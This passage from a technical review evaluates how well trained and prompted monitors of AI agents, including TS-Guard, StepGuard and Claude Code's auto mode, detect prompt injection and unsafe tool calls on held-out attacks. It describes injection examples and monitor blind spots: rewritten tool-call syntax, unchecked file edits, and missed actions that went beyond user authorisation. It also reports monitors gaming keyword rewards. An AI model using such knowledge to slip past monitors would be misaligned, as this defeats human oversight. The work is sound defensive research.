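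Fomin merged two of the datasets, which left 17 to hold out. Six contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. In a pooled split, any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label. For example, more than 10,000 password-extraction attempts share a system prompt containing the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier could label all of them correctly from the system prompt alone.

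Holding out the dataset removes this advantage, but the score is hard to interpret. AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only attacks, because there are no benign prompts to rank them against. Recall can be, but a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 comes from pooling the predictions for all the held-out datasets. It therefore compares attacks scored by one classifier with benign prompts scored by another, and part of the loss may come from slight differences between the classifiers' scales.

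Holding out a dataset that contains only one class can also teach the classifier a false association between a type of text and a label. The Enron dataset contains ordinary company emails, and LLMail-Inject contains emails with attacks. Removing LLMail-Inject leaves the 10,000 Enron emails, which can bias the classifier toward labeling emails as harmless. Removing Enron leaves mostly attack emails, which can have the opposite effect. Held-out accuracy was 71.4% on LLMail-Inject and 82.6% on Enron, the lowest of the five benign datasets. When the training data included Enron emails, accuracy on other Enron emails was 99.2%. These results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

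Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *False Sense of Security*. They trained similar classifiers, each on one benign and one malicious dataset. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but those trained on Alpaca (ordinary instructions) and ForbiddenQuestions (harmful questions) caught between 0% and 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, depending on the language model. Random guessing would have caught half. The classifiers probably failed because they had learned to label instructions as harmless, and most of HarmBench's requests are phrased as instructions.

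A further experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. Where the team then had GPT-4o rephrase those versions, the classifiers flagged 0% to 17% of them.

One-class datasets explain only part of Fomin's gap. On five datasets that contain a real mix of attacks and benign prompts, holding each one out still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average. Accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold, so this drop reflects bad thresholds as well as bad ranking and can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point drop in AUROC.

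### Features tied to a dataset

Fomin also looked for the features responsible. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, provided the inputs for a second classifier. For each feature $j$, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset $i$ was held out, $w_j^{(-i)}$, and recorded the worst case:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

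A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 25%. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The Llama share would be 14% with a cutoff of 30%, or 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

"Shortcut" may be too strong a word for some of these features. If only one dataset contains password theft, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Six of Llama's 14 features depend on the password-extraction dataset.

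Removing all 14 features hardly changed the held-out AUROC, which went from 0.867 to 0.866 on average over the mixed datasets. The remaining features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

A broader attempt to remove information about dataset identity from the activations raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify its attacks, so removing it can make detection worse.

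### Cheap checks

Four checks would have exposed most of these problems before anyone tested on a second benchmark. They take little work compared with training a large monitor.

| Check | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Train a word-frequency classifier | 0.999 on AgentDrift | Wording alone separates the classes |
| Search for fixed strings | 0.998 on AgentDojo | Detecting planted text is enough for a near-perfect score |
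| Mask names and score again | AlignmentCheck lost 0.091 on AgentDrift without tool names | The monitor uses the names |
| Run an untrained monitor on the same items | 0.930 on AgentDojo | A trained monitor has to beat this to justify its training |

A high baseline doesn't prove that a particular monitor relies on the shortcut. The rebuilt DriftNet reads the text of AgentDojo's tool results, so its score of 0.956 could come entirely from the attack strings. The sequence model isn't given that text, so its score of 0.840 must come from something else.

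Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a monitor's gain over the best rule that ignores the content of a run. They studied monitors that name the step at which a task went wrong. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because of how people had defined the labels. Their measure is

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

where $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the monitor's accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best rule based only on position. To avoid picking a rule that just got lucky, they choose it on half of the runs and score it on the other half. A monitor with 90% accuracy has a gain of −5 points if the rule gets 95%. The same subtraction works for attack monitors, with a word-frequency classifier or a string search as the baseline.

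Masking is informative mainly when the score drops. If it doesn't drop, the monitor may have switched to another cue, as the word-frequency classifier did on AgentDrift.

An untrained monitor can also fail because of what it reads. Naagarajan and Streif asked a general language model whether each customer-service run had failed, and its AUROC was 0.433. A successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message, and the model couldn't see the database that showed the difference. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the model that generated AgentDrift review the finished trajectories. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless lookalikes, typically because their tool results looked suspicious. AlignmentCheck avoids this problem because it never reads tool results. For a fair baseline, a tester should therefore try more than one prompt and vary what the model reads.

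## Monitors trained by reinforcement learning

The five detectors that failed to transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo were trained to fit labels directly. Some developers use reinforcement learning instead, partly because they expect the resulting monitors to cope better with unfamiliar attacks. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues released in January 2026, is a good test of this because its developers evaluated it on agents and attacks from outside its training data. Two other papers have since retested it.

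### TS-Guard's reward and training data

TS-Guard starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and is trained only with GRPO. Before each tool call, it writes a short analysis, then answers its three questions about the user's request, the source of the action and the action's harm. It rates harm as 0 (safe), 0.5 (controversial) or 1 (unsafe). During training, each wrong answer lowers the reward by a third of a point.

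Because the three answers are weighted equally, a response with the right harm rating but the other two answers wrong earns 1/3, while a response with the wrong harm rating but the other two right earns 2/3. If both appear in the same group, GRPO favours the one with the wrong rating. This may be rare, since the three answers are usually right or wrong together, and Mou and colleagues found that rewarding all three gave higher F1 scores and fewer false positives than rewarding the rating alone.

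The training data contain 673 steps from AgentAlign, a collection of malicious and harmless requests to agents, and 1,520 from Agent Security Bench (ASB), in which attackers plant instructions in the user's prompt or in a tool result. The ASB training steps come from three of its ten domains: academic search, autonomous driving and system administration. The other seven, which include finance, law and medicine, are for testing.

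Two further tests use AgentHarm and AgentDojo, which are absent from training. AgentHarm contains malicious requests, as AgentAlign does, and AgentDojo contains planted instructions, as ASB does. The tools, tasks and authors are therefore new to TS-Guard, but both basic attack mechanisms were in its training data.

### What the accuracies hide

Mou and colleagues mainly report results in strict mode, which counts controversial steps as unsafe. They gave the untrained Qwen2.5-7B the same prompt as TS-Guard and scored it the same way. The false-positive rates below follow from their published accuracies, recalls and class counts.

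| Test | Share of steps that are unsafe | Untrained accuracy | TS-Guard accuracy | TS-Guard recall | TS-Guard false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, seven new domains | 48% | 52.10% | 94.97% | 93.85% | 4% |
| AgentHarm | 72% | 67.99% | 84.81% | 96.95% | 46% |
| AgentDojo | 29% | 43.97% | 91.72% | 89.49% | 7% |

The untrained model flags almost everything, including 78% of the safe steps in ASB and AgentDojo and 88% of those in AgentHarm. Much of the improvement from training came from fewer false alarms. Training lowered recall on AgentDojo from 99% to 89%.

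It is tempting to subtract the accuracies and say that TS-Guard loses 10 points on AgentHarm and 3 on AgentDojo. But accuracy depends on the mix of classes. If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe steps,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{false-positive rate})$$

AgentHarm consists mostly of unsafe steps, so a monitor with high recall can score well there despite a poor false-positive rate. A monitor that flagged every step would score 72%. If AgentHarm had ASB's mix of classes and TS-Guard kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its score would fall from 84.81% to about 75%, and the loss would be 20 points instead of 10. With AgentDojo's mix, the score would be about 66%.

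The labelling rules for AgentHarm and ASB also differ. In strict mode, every AgentHarm step taken for a malicious request counts as unsafe, even a harmless search, so the monitor only has to judge the request. That can be hard, because harmless requests may use the same tools. For example, one user asks for an AI-generated video about nature, and another asks for a fake video of two politicians presented as real. In ASB, a step counts as unsafe if it calls one of the attacker's tools. To measure the generalisation gap for AgentHarm cleanly, a tester would have to train a second TS-Guard with some AgentHarm steps and score both versions on the remaining steps.

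The ASB result may also involve a shortcut. In several ASB examples printed in the paper, the tool list puts the attacker's tool last, after the agent's two ordinary tools. If that order holds throughout the dataset, a monitor could label the steps in any domain by checking whether the agent called the last tool on the list. Shuffling the lists would show whether TS-Guard does this.

Mou and colleagues checked for leaks between the training and test sets by comparing the embeddings of their requests and tool descriptions, and found very few close matches. This makes copied tasks unlikely, but the comparison leaves out the tool results, which contain many of the planted instructions, and it would not detect a tool order shared by both sets.

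### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Mou and colleagues also trained one version of TS-Guard by supervised fine-tuning and another by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone did best, and they conclude that it generalises better to varied agent trajectories. GRPO learns from differences between sampled answers, and they suggest that the supervised stage left fewer differences to learn from. That stage lowered the average entropy of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable each next word is, from 0.74 to 0.61.

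The experiment supports only the conclusion that reinforcement learning alone made the best monitor from these 2,193 steps. A method that scores five points higher on both familiar and new attacks is better, but its generalisation gap is the same size. The comparison also covers only one base model and one training set, and Mou and colleagues don't mention repeating the training runs. The supervised version's performance also depends on the quality of the worked answers it imitates.

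*RePolicy* (2026) trains a monitor to select a safety policy and then apply it. Reinforcement learning improved this monitor much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning raised the F1 score on unsafe cases from 58.47 to 86.95, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning step, then raised it to 88.15. GRPO improved results on five of six benchmarks, but on the sixth, OpenAgentSafety, it lowered the score from 72.20 to 62.79.

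*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), from a neighbouring field, provides the most direct comparison on held-out attack types. It studies language models that sort security alerts, closing false alarms and keeping real attacks open. The training data excluded ten attack types, and six GRPO runs started from the same supervised model.

| Real attacks wrongly closed | Familiar types | Held-out types |
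|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 11% | 36% |
| After GRPO (range over six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% |

All six GRPO runs made the model worse on both groups because they made it more likely to close alerts in general. The paper's hypothesis is that the reward encouraged this, and that performance fell most on unfamiliar attacks because the model already rated those least likely to be real. A fivefold penalty for closing alerts about real attacks, the obvious remedy, had mixed effects.

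The held-out group covers ten attack types, but 56 of its 83 alerts involve just one, the use of emergency-access accounts when there is no emergency. The GRPO models closed 41 to 55 of these 56 alerts. The supervised model closed 25 after one pass through its training data and 10 after two, so more supervised training improved results on this type, while reinforcement learning made them worse. This is a serious counterexample to the general claim, but it comes mostly from one type of attack, and the task was not monitoring agents.

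### TS-Guard on other tests

In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested TS-Guard alongside their own newer monitor, StepGuard. The check was not fully independent, because the two teams share an author and a laboratory, and Zheng and colleagues had an interest in StepGuard doing better. However, their tests were much more varied. The table cells show accuracies.

| Test | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | TS-Guard | Gain (points) |
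|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo steps | 83.0% | 91.7% | 8.7 |
| AgentHarm steps, without the controversial ones | 73.1% | 76.2% | 3.1 |
| R-Judge (whole runs) | 62.2% | 78.6% | 16.4 |
| ASSE-Security (whole runs) | 62.9% | 79.2% | 16.3 |
| ATBench (whole runs) | 56.4% | 56.6% | 0.2 |
| 100 human-verified runs | not reported | 56.0% | unknown |

The untrained model is the right comparison for TS-Guard, which was built from it. Zheng and colleagues counted TS-Guard's 0.5 rating as unsafe, which matches strict mode. They had also tried counting it as safe, but that scored worse. However, TS-Guard used its original prompt, which allowed three ratings, while the untrained model used a new prompt that asked only for "safe" or "unsafe".

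The untrained model's score on AgentDojo depends heavily on the prompt. Both papers use the same 1,220 steps and get the same score for TS-Guard. The untrained model scores 44.0% with the original prompt in strict mode, 74.7% with the same prompt if the middle rating, 0.5, counts as safe, and 83.0% with the new prompt. The gain from training is therefore 48 points over the original prompt in strict mode, but 9 points over the new prompt. Part of the 48-point gain reflects the untrained model's poor use of the middle rating.

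Among the tests that include a baseline, TS-Guard did worst on *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which contains 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs. In some runs, a risk planted early causes harm several turns later. TS-Guard's F1 score of 21.8% implies that it caught only about one unsafe run in eight. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.8%, which implies about one in six. *ATBench* reports 53.4% for the same untrained model with another prompt, so the choice of prompt mattered more here than TS-Guard's training did.

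Unfamiliar attacks may not fully explain TS-Guard's results on ATBench. TS-Guard is prompted to judge only the current action, while ATBench labels only whole runs. R-Judge and ASSE-Security have the same mismatch, and training still helped there, but ATBench runs are much longer. They average about 3,950 tokens, compared with 470 in R-Judge, and TS-Guard was trained on prompts of at most 4,096 tokens, including the instructions. To check the effects of the mismatch and of run length, a tester could run TS-Guard on every step of an ATBench run, flag the run if any step is flagged, and report results for short and long runs separately.

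The 100 human-verified runs come from an NVIDIA dataset of agent attacks. Half are unsafe, a quarter contain an attack that the agent did not carry out, and a quarter are ordinary. TS-Guard's accuracy and F1 score imply that it flagged 17 of the 50 unsafe runs and 11 of the 50 safe ones. With only 100 runs, its 56% accuracy is statistically compatible with guessing. It is also unclear whether training helped, because there is no score for the untrained model.

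### The same action in another syntax

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) changed only the way an action is written, whereas a new benchmark changes many things at once. A program rewrote each proposed tool call in Mou and colleagues' test steps as a Python call or a shell command, and checked that it could recover the original call exactly. The tool, arguments, request, history and correct label stayed the same.

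Writing tool calls as shell commands raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo from 7.8% to 29%, and the monitor newly blocked 196 of 868 safe steps. The rate rose by 38 percentage points on ASB, the source of much of its training data. Python raised the rate much less, by about 5 points on AgentDojo. TS-Guard was trained on tool calls in JSON, and an unfamiliar format apparently makes it more likely to flag a step as unsafe.

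StepGuard was also trained on JSON calls, but its false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose by only 0.3 points. Large general models hardly changed either. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found four of the five specialised monitors they tested unstable, and say that five are too few to show which property kept StepGuard stable. They didn't test the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, so TS-Guard's weakness may come from its base model rather than its training.

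A tester can add this check to any held-out evaluation with little extra work. A developer can also avoid the problem for simple commands by converting them back to JSON before the monitor reads them, but this won't work for arbitrary code.

### How StepGuard tries to block shortcuts

StepGuard starts from the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and after its supervised stage it trains on 4,000 further examples with GRPO. The generated trajectories come in groups of four, which would look like this for the email assistant:

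- The assistant reads the stranger's email and sends the budget file. This run is unsafe.
- It reads the same email, refuses the instruction in one sentence and usually stops.
- It reads the same email, points out the risk and finishes the summary safely.
- In a separate run with the same tools, the user asks it to send a file to a colleague, and it does.

A monitor will wrongly flag the two safe runs that contain a planted instruction if it flags all such instructions, and will wrongly flag the run in which the user asked for a file to be sent if it flags every outgoing file.

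Zheng and colleagues tested parts of this design with supervised training, keeping the number of examples fixed. Labelling intermediate steps as well as finished runs raised average accuracy on the three whole-run benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%. Adding the benign runs with the same tools raised the F1 score on AgentHarm steps from 69.2% to 75.2%.

The design leaves at least one obvious cue, because the agent comments on the risk in both safe continuations of an attack. A monitor could learn to treat any run with such a comment as safe, even if the agent then sends the file. A tester could check for this by inserting the same comments into unsafe runs.

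Zheng and colleagues also manually reviewed all 575 mistakes StepGuard made on their benchmarks. Of the 307 false positives, 134 were legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and 79 were runs in which the agent handled suspicious content safely. The groups of four are meant to prevent these two kinds of mistake, which still account for 69% of the false positives.

### StepGuard's reward and class weights

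StepGuard receives half of its reward for the verdict and half for the risk category, but unlike TS-Guard, it receives no reward when its verdict is wrong.

After the supervised stage, StepGuard flagged too much. It was right about 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. To correct this, Zheng and colleagues multiply each GRPO advantage by two weights, $A' = c\,\omega A$. The weight $c$ is half the batch size divided by the number of examples in that class, so it favours the rarer class. The weight $\omega$ favours the class with the lower accuracy:

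$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda\max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda\max(\Delta, 0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the accuracy on safe examples minus the accuracy on unsafe ones, minus a chosen target difference, and $\lambda$ is 2. If accuracy is 70% on safe examples and 90% on unsafe ones, and the target difference is zero, safe examples get a weight of 1.4 and unsafe ones a weight of 1. In practice the method ignores very small differences and limits the weights.

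| Training | Accuracy | Safe examples right | Unsafe examples right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 79.7% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 81.5% | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Then GRPO with fixed class weights | 81.8% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Then GRPO with adaptive weights | 82.2% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

Overall accuracy rose by only 2.5 points from the first row to the last, while StepGuard became much more lenient. Much of the effect of reinforcement learning was therefore to move StepGuard's threshold between safe and unsafe. The alert-sorting models also became more lenient, with much worse results.

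The effect looks larger on the 100 human-verified runs, where accuracy rose from 67% after supervised training to 75% with ordinary GRPO and 82% with the adaptive weights. StepGuard's data generator wasn't used to produce these runs, and Zheng and colleagues didn't use them to choose a checkpoint. These results are the best evidence for reinforcement learning, but each gain amounts to only seven or eight runs.

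### StepGuard on unseen sources

On the larger tests, the final version of StepGuard did better than its untrained base model every time.

| Test | Untrained Qwen3-4B | StepGuard | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo steps | 86.6% | 95.7% | 9.1 |
| AgentHarm steps, without the controversial ones | 72.1% | 73.8% | 1.7 |
| R-Judge (whole runs) | 70.0% | 89.2% | 19.2 |
| ASSE-Security (whole runs) | 84.6% | 88.6% | 4.0 |
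| ATBench (whole runs) | 57.0% | 71.2% | 14.2 |

ATBench is more closely related to StepGuard than to TS-Guard. StepGuard's generator takes its risk types from ATBench's classification, both projects build each matching pair of safe and unsafe runs from one plan, and their teams overlap. But different language models wrote the two datasets, so the 14-point gain can't come only from one model's writing habits.

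The gain is larger on R-Judge, which is more distant, but supervised training can also transfer to it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 2,000 trajectories from ATBench's generator, without reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0% to 87.6%.

Zheng and colleagues also held out six of ATBench's eight risk sources. They trained one model on only the remaining two, malicious user instructions and indirect prompt injection, and another on all eight, using the same total number of examples for each model.

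| Training | Accuracy on the two sources | Accuracy on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Two sources | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| All eight sources | 82.2% | 76.8% |

On the six held-out sources, the model trained on only two sources scores 1.9 points lower than the model trained on all eight and keeps 93% of the training gain. But the model trained on all eight is also 5.9 points better on the two shared sources, even though it saw fewer examples from them. Varied training seems to have helped on all the sources, so it is hard to attribute the 1.9 points to the missing ones. Some of the six are also similar to indirect prompt injection. In tool-description injection, for example, the agent also obeys instructions hidden in text that it should not trust.

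This experiment used only supervised training. It is good evidence that a monitor can transfer between related risk sources, but it can't show what reinforcement learning adds.

A smaller experiment comes closer to a held-out comparison for reinforcement learning. StepGuard gained little on AgentHarm, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that its training data contained too few openly harmful requests, so they added 1,000 to the GRPO data. Accuracy on AgentHarm steps rose from 73.8% to 82.1%, and F1 from 75.2% to 83.0%.

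If the original StepGuard is treated as the held-out version, it kept about 17% of the training gain in accuracy and 54% of the gain in F1. The two figures differ because training also changed how readily the monitor flags a step. Both are rough because the original data already contained some harmful requests and the second version had more training examples. Even so, the benefit of including the missing type of attack was much larger in this test than in the test on six risk sources.

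### High reward, worse accuracy

The reward during training can be as misleading as a pooled test score. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained GuardAdvisor, a monitor that reads users' prompts rather than agent runs, so it offers only indirect evidence here. GuardAdvisor starts from the same base model as TS-Guard and is trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with no examples shared between the two stages.

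When the harmless prompts for GRPO resembled those from the supervised stage, the reward became nearly perfect but accuracy on harmless test prompts got worse. Huang and colleagues give no figures for this run. The monitor had probably learned to recognise particular kinds of harmless text, such as maths problems. Recognising these earned full reward without teaching it what makes a prompt harmless. GRPO also has little left to learn from once nearly every sampled answer is right.

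Their remedy was to use harmless datasets in GRPO that had not appeared in the supervised stage.

| Training | Harmless prompts right | Harmful prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Then GRPO with one new dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| Then GRPO with seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

Increasing the number of new datasets from one to seven raised the score on harmless prompts by 12 points but lowered the score on harmful ones by almost as much, so much of the gain again came from the monitor becoming more lenient. Balancing the categories improved both scores.

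The form of the reward also matters. Huang and colleagues first rewarded answers that shared keywords with the reference answer. The reward approached its maximum within six training steps, because the monitor could label a prompt harmful, explain why it was harmless, and still score well. They replaced this reward with one from a language model that checks whether the label is correct and the explanation agrees with it.

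Rewarding a monitor for word overlap can work. *AgentWatcher* (2026) used GRPO to train a monitor for prompt injection and compared a right-or-wrong reward with one based on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The monitor trained with the right-or-wrong reward caught slightly more attacks in some tests but slightly reduced normal performance on AgentDojo. The BLEU reward gave a better overall balance between catching attacks and preserving normal performance. The choice of reward made only a modest difference because the untrained monitor already stopped most attacks.

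### What a full rotation would require

None of these studies holds out each attack family in turn when training a monitor by reinforcement learning. Dingeto and Leeney held out each family in turn for their small classifier of tool results, and a similar test of StepGuard could use its eight risk sources as the families.

The tester would first need more data for the rare ones. StepGuard's generator produced 6,804 usable records of indirect prompt injection but only 239 of malicious user instructions. Some of the test attacks should also come from another generator or from human authors. Then, for each family:

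1. Build two training sets of equal size, one without the family and one with it.
2. From each set, train one monitor by supervised fine-tuning, one by GRPO, and one by both in sequence, all from the same base model.
3. Keep the held-out family out of both training stages and out of the data used to choose a checkpoint. Remove any description of it from the prompt too. (TS-Guard's prompt lists nine categories of risk, including prompt injection.)
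4. Score all six monitors and a well-prompted untrained model on the same new attacks and matched benign runs.
5. Repeat the training with three random seeds.

The main measure should be AUROC, because reinforcement learning often changes how readily a monitor raises an alert. These monitors write a verdict instead of a score, but the tester can sample 20 verdicts for each run and use the share that are "unsafe" as the score.

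To find out whether reinforcement learning generalises better, the tester would compare the two generalisation gaps for each family $k$:

$$D_k = \text{gap}_k^{\text{supervised}} - \text{gap}_k^{\text{GRPO}}$$

A positive $D_k$ means that the score of the monitor trained by reinforcement learning dropped less on the new family. If $D_k$ had a standard deviation of 0.05 across the eight families, the 95% interval for its mean would be about ±0.04. The tester should report the held-out scores alongside $D_k$, because a monitor that learns little also has a small gap.

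The amount of computing would be manageable. Zheng and colleagues needed about two GPU-hours for supervised training and six for reinforcement learning. At those rates, the whole rotation would take about 670 GPU-hours, or a week on the four GPUs they used.

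## What held-out scores predict about deployment

Holding out each attack family in turn gives a recall for every family, but a deployed monitor encounters both familiar and new attacks, among far more harmless sessions. To forecast its performance from held-out scores, a developer has to estimate what share of attacks will be new and how rare attacks are.

### A mixture of familiar and new attacks

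If a share $q$ of attacks comes from families that the monitor never trained on, its expected recall in use is

$$R = (1-q)\,R_{\text{known}} + q\,R_{\text{new}}$$

Here $R_{\text{known}}$ is the recall on fresh attacks from the training families, and $R_{\text{new}}$ is the mean recall on held-out families. If recall is 0.92 on known families and 0.60 on new ones, and 30% of attacks come from new families ($q = 0.3$), the expected recall is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 0.82. A developer who relied on a pooled split would expect 0.92, in effect assuming that $q$ is zero.

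In this example, the new families account for 30% of the attacks but 68% of the misses. They account for only 22% of the attacks that the monitor catches, so a developer who estimated $q$ from past alerts would get too low a value.

The share $q$ also changes over time. Attackers whose usual tricks stop working will try others, so a monitor that is good at catching known attacks pushes $q$ up. If attackers settle on the family that the monitor handles worst, the worst fold is a better forecast than the mean. The worst fold scored 0.58 in the earlier example with seven families, and the monitor could do even worse on a family that nobody has collected. An agent's own mistakes aren't chosen to exploit the monitor's weak points, so the mean is a better forecast for mistakes than for attacks.

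### When attacks are rare

Recall doesn't show how many false alarms the staff will have to read. If a share $\pi$ of sessions contains an attack and the monitor's false-positive rate is $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Abbasi and colleagues estimated how precise their combined model, which uses tool counts and general behaviour, would be when attacks are rare. On AgentDrift's ordinary split, the model has an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. At those rates, if 2% of sessions are attacked, the model would catch about 15 of the 20 attacks in 1,000 sessions and also flag about 188 harmless sessions, giving a precision of 7.6%. With one attack per 1,000 sessions, precision falls to 0.4%.

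Most published tests can't reveal this problem directly. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, and none varied the share of attacks or other anomalies in the test set. That share ranged from 16% to 86% across the test sets that contained both anomalous and normal examples.

Precision also depends on the type of harmless session. The combined model flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions with suspicious-looking content. With 2% of sessions attacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all had suspicious-looking content.

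AlignmentCheck, the prompted monitor that did well on both benchmarks, has the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues applied its released decision rule to AgentDojo, again assuming that 2% of sessions are attacked.

| Model behind AlignmentCheck | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |

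The AUROCs are almost equal, but precision is more than three times as high with Claude as with Llama. The precision with Claude is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, and the advantage disappears on AgentDrift, where precision is 0.054 with Claude and 0.073 with Llama.

When attacks are rare, false positives usually affect precision more than missed attacks do. The table below shows precision when 2% of sessions are attacked.

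| Recall | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 65% | 27% |
| 0.82 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 55% | 20% |

Precision falls by 10 points when a monitor's recall drops from 0.92 to 0.60 at a 1% false-positive rate. It falls by 38 points when recall stays at 0.92 and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%. A held-out test therefore needs unfamiliar benign sessions as much as unfamiliar attacks.

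### Why the threshold needs its own test

Alerts depend on where the scores fall relative to the threshold, and AUROC does not measure this. In the earlier example with ten runs of an email assistant, the AUROC was 0.96 and the threshold was 0.5. Suppose a new mail system halves all ten scores. The AUROC is still 0.96, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the monitor never raises an alert.

The detectors tested on new AgentDrift domains either raised far too many alerts or missed most attacks. Even an untrained monitor can have this problem. When Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold for AlignmentCheck with Llama on AgentDojo runs instead of AgentDrift runs, its recall on AgentDojo fell by 7.5 points and its false-positive rate by 6.4 points.

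A held-out test reveals such failures only if the tester freezes the threshold in advance.

### Does the better monitor stay better?

Inflated scores would matter less if they still ranked monitors correctly. Research on image models gives some reason for optimism. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. It held across model designs, training settings, training-set sizes and training times, including on satellite images and wildlife photographs. It was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a collection of tissue images.

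The correlation can also be negative. Abbasi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Teney, Lin and colleagues that found such cases in real datasets. In those cases, a developer who chooses the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data gets a less robust one.

Studies of agent monitors have found both weak correlations and reversals. In the ACE corpus, trained detectors beat prompted models by a wide margin in pooled tests but by almost nothing on new attack families. On AgentDrift, the ranking of three detectors reversed when the tools were new. This is probably because candidate monitors often read different inputs, and the monitor that gains the most from an input in a pooled test can also lose the most when that input is unfamiliar.

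These comparisons are between pooled scores and held-out scores. There is much less evidence about how well held-out scores predict performance in deployment. Even when two monitors keep the same ranking, the gap between them can change a lot. StepGuard was 4 points more accurate than TS-Guard on AgentDojo steps and 26 points more accurate on the 100 human-verified runs.

### Monitors on real agent traffic

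No laboratory or institute appears to have published a direct comparison of a monitor's held-out scores with its later performance in deployment, though several have published results that answer part of the question.

The most detailed results are for auto mode, a monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. The monitor is a general language model with a long prompt, and it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results on three datasets.

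| Data | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The miss rate is three times as high on the real actions, but the two sets contain different behaviour. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The monitor probably has fewer chances to make that mistake when an agent tries to send secrets to an outside server.

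The 17% miss rate is also a rough estimate. With only 52 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the monitor and to decide what it should read, so they are not a held-out set. They also include only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, so subtler cases may be missing. Both the reuse and the selection would tend to make the true miss rate higher than 17%.

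The false-positive rate of 0.4% is per tool call. If errors were independent, a session with 50 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of blocks would be correct. Auto mode can tolerate these wrong blocks because each usually leads to only one retry, in which the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.

In an outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk is not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, far more than the 17% above. They attribute the difference to the workload, since they chose ambiguous cases on purpose.

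They also found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the monitor, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without a check. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the monitor missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. If $c$ is the share of dangerous actions that reach a monitor, its recall in use is

$$R_{\text{use}} = c \cdot R_{\text{read}}$$

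where $R_{\text{read}}$ is its recall on the actions it reads. The figures from Ji and colleagues imply that $c$ was about 64%, since 0.64 × 0.297 gives the overall recall of 19%. A held-out test that passes every action to the monitor measures only $R_{\text{read}}$, and would overestimate recall in use even if its attacks were perfectly realistic.

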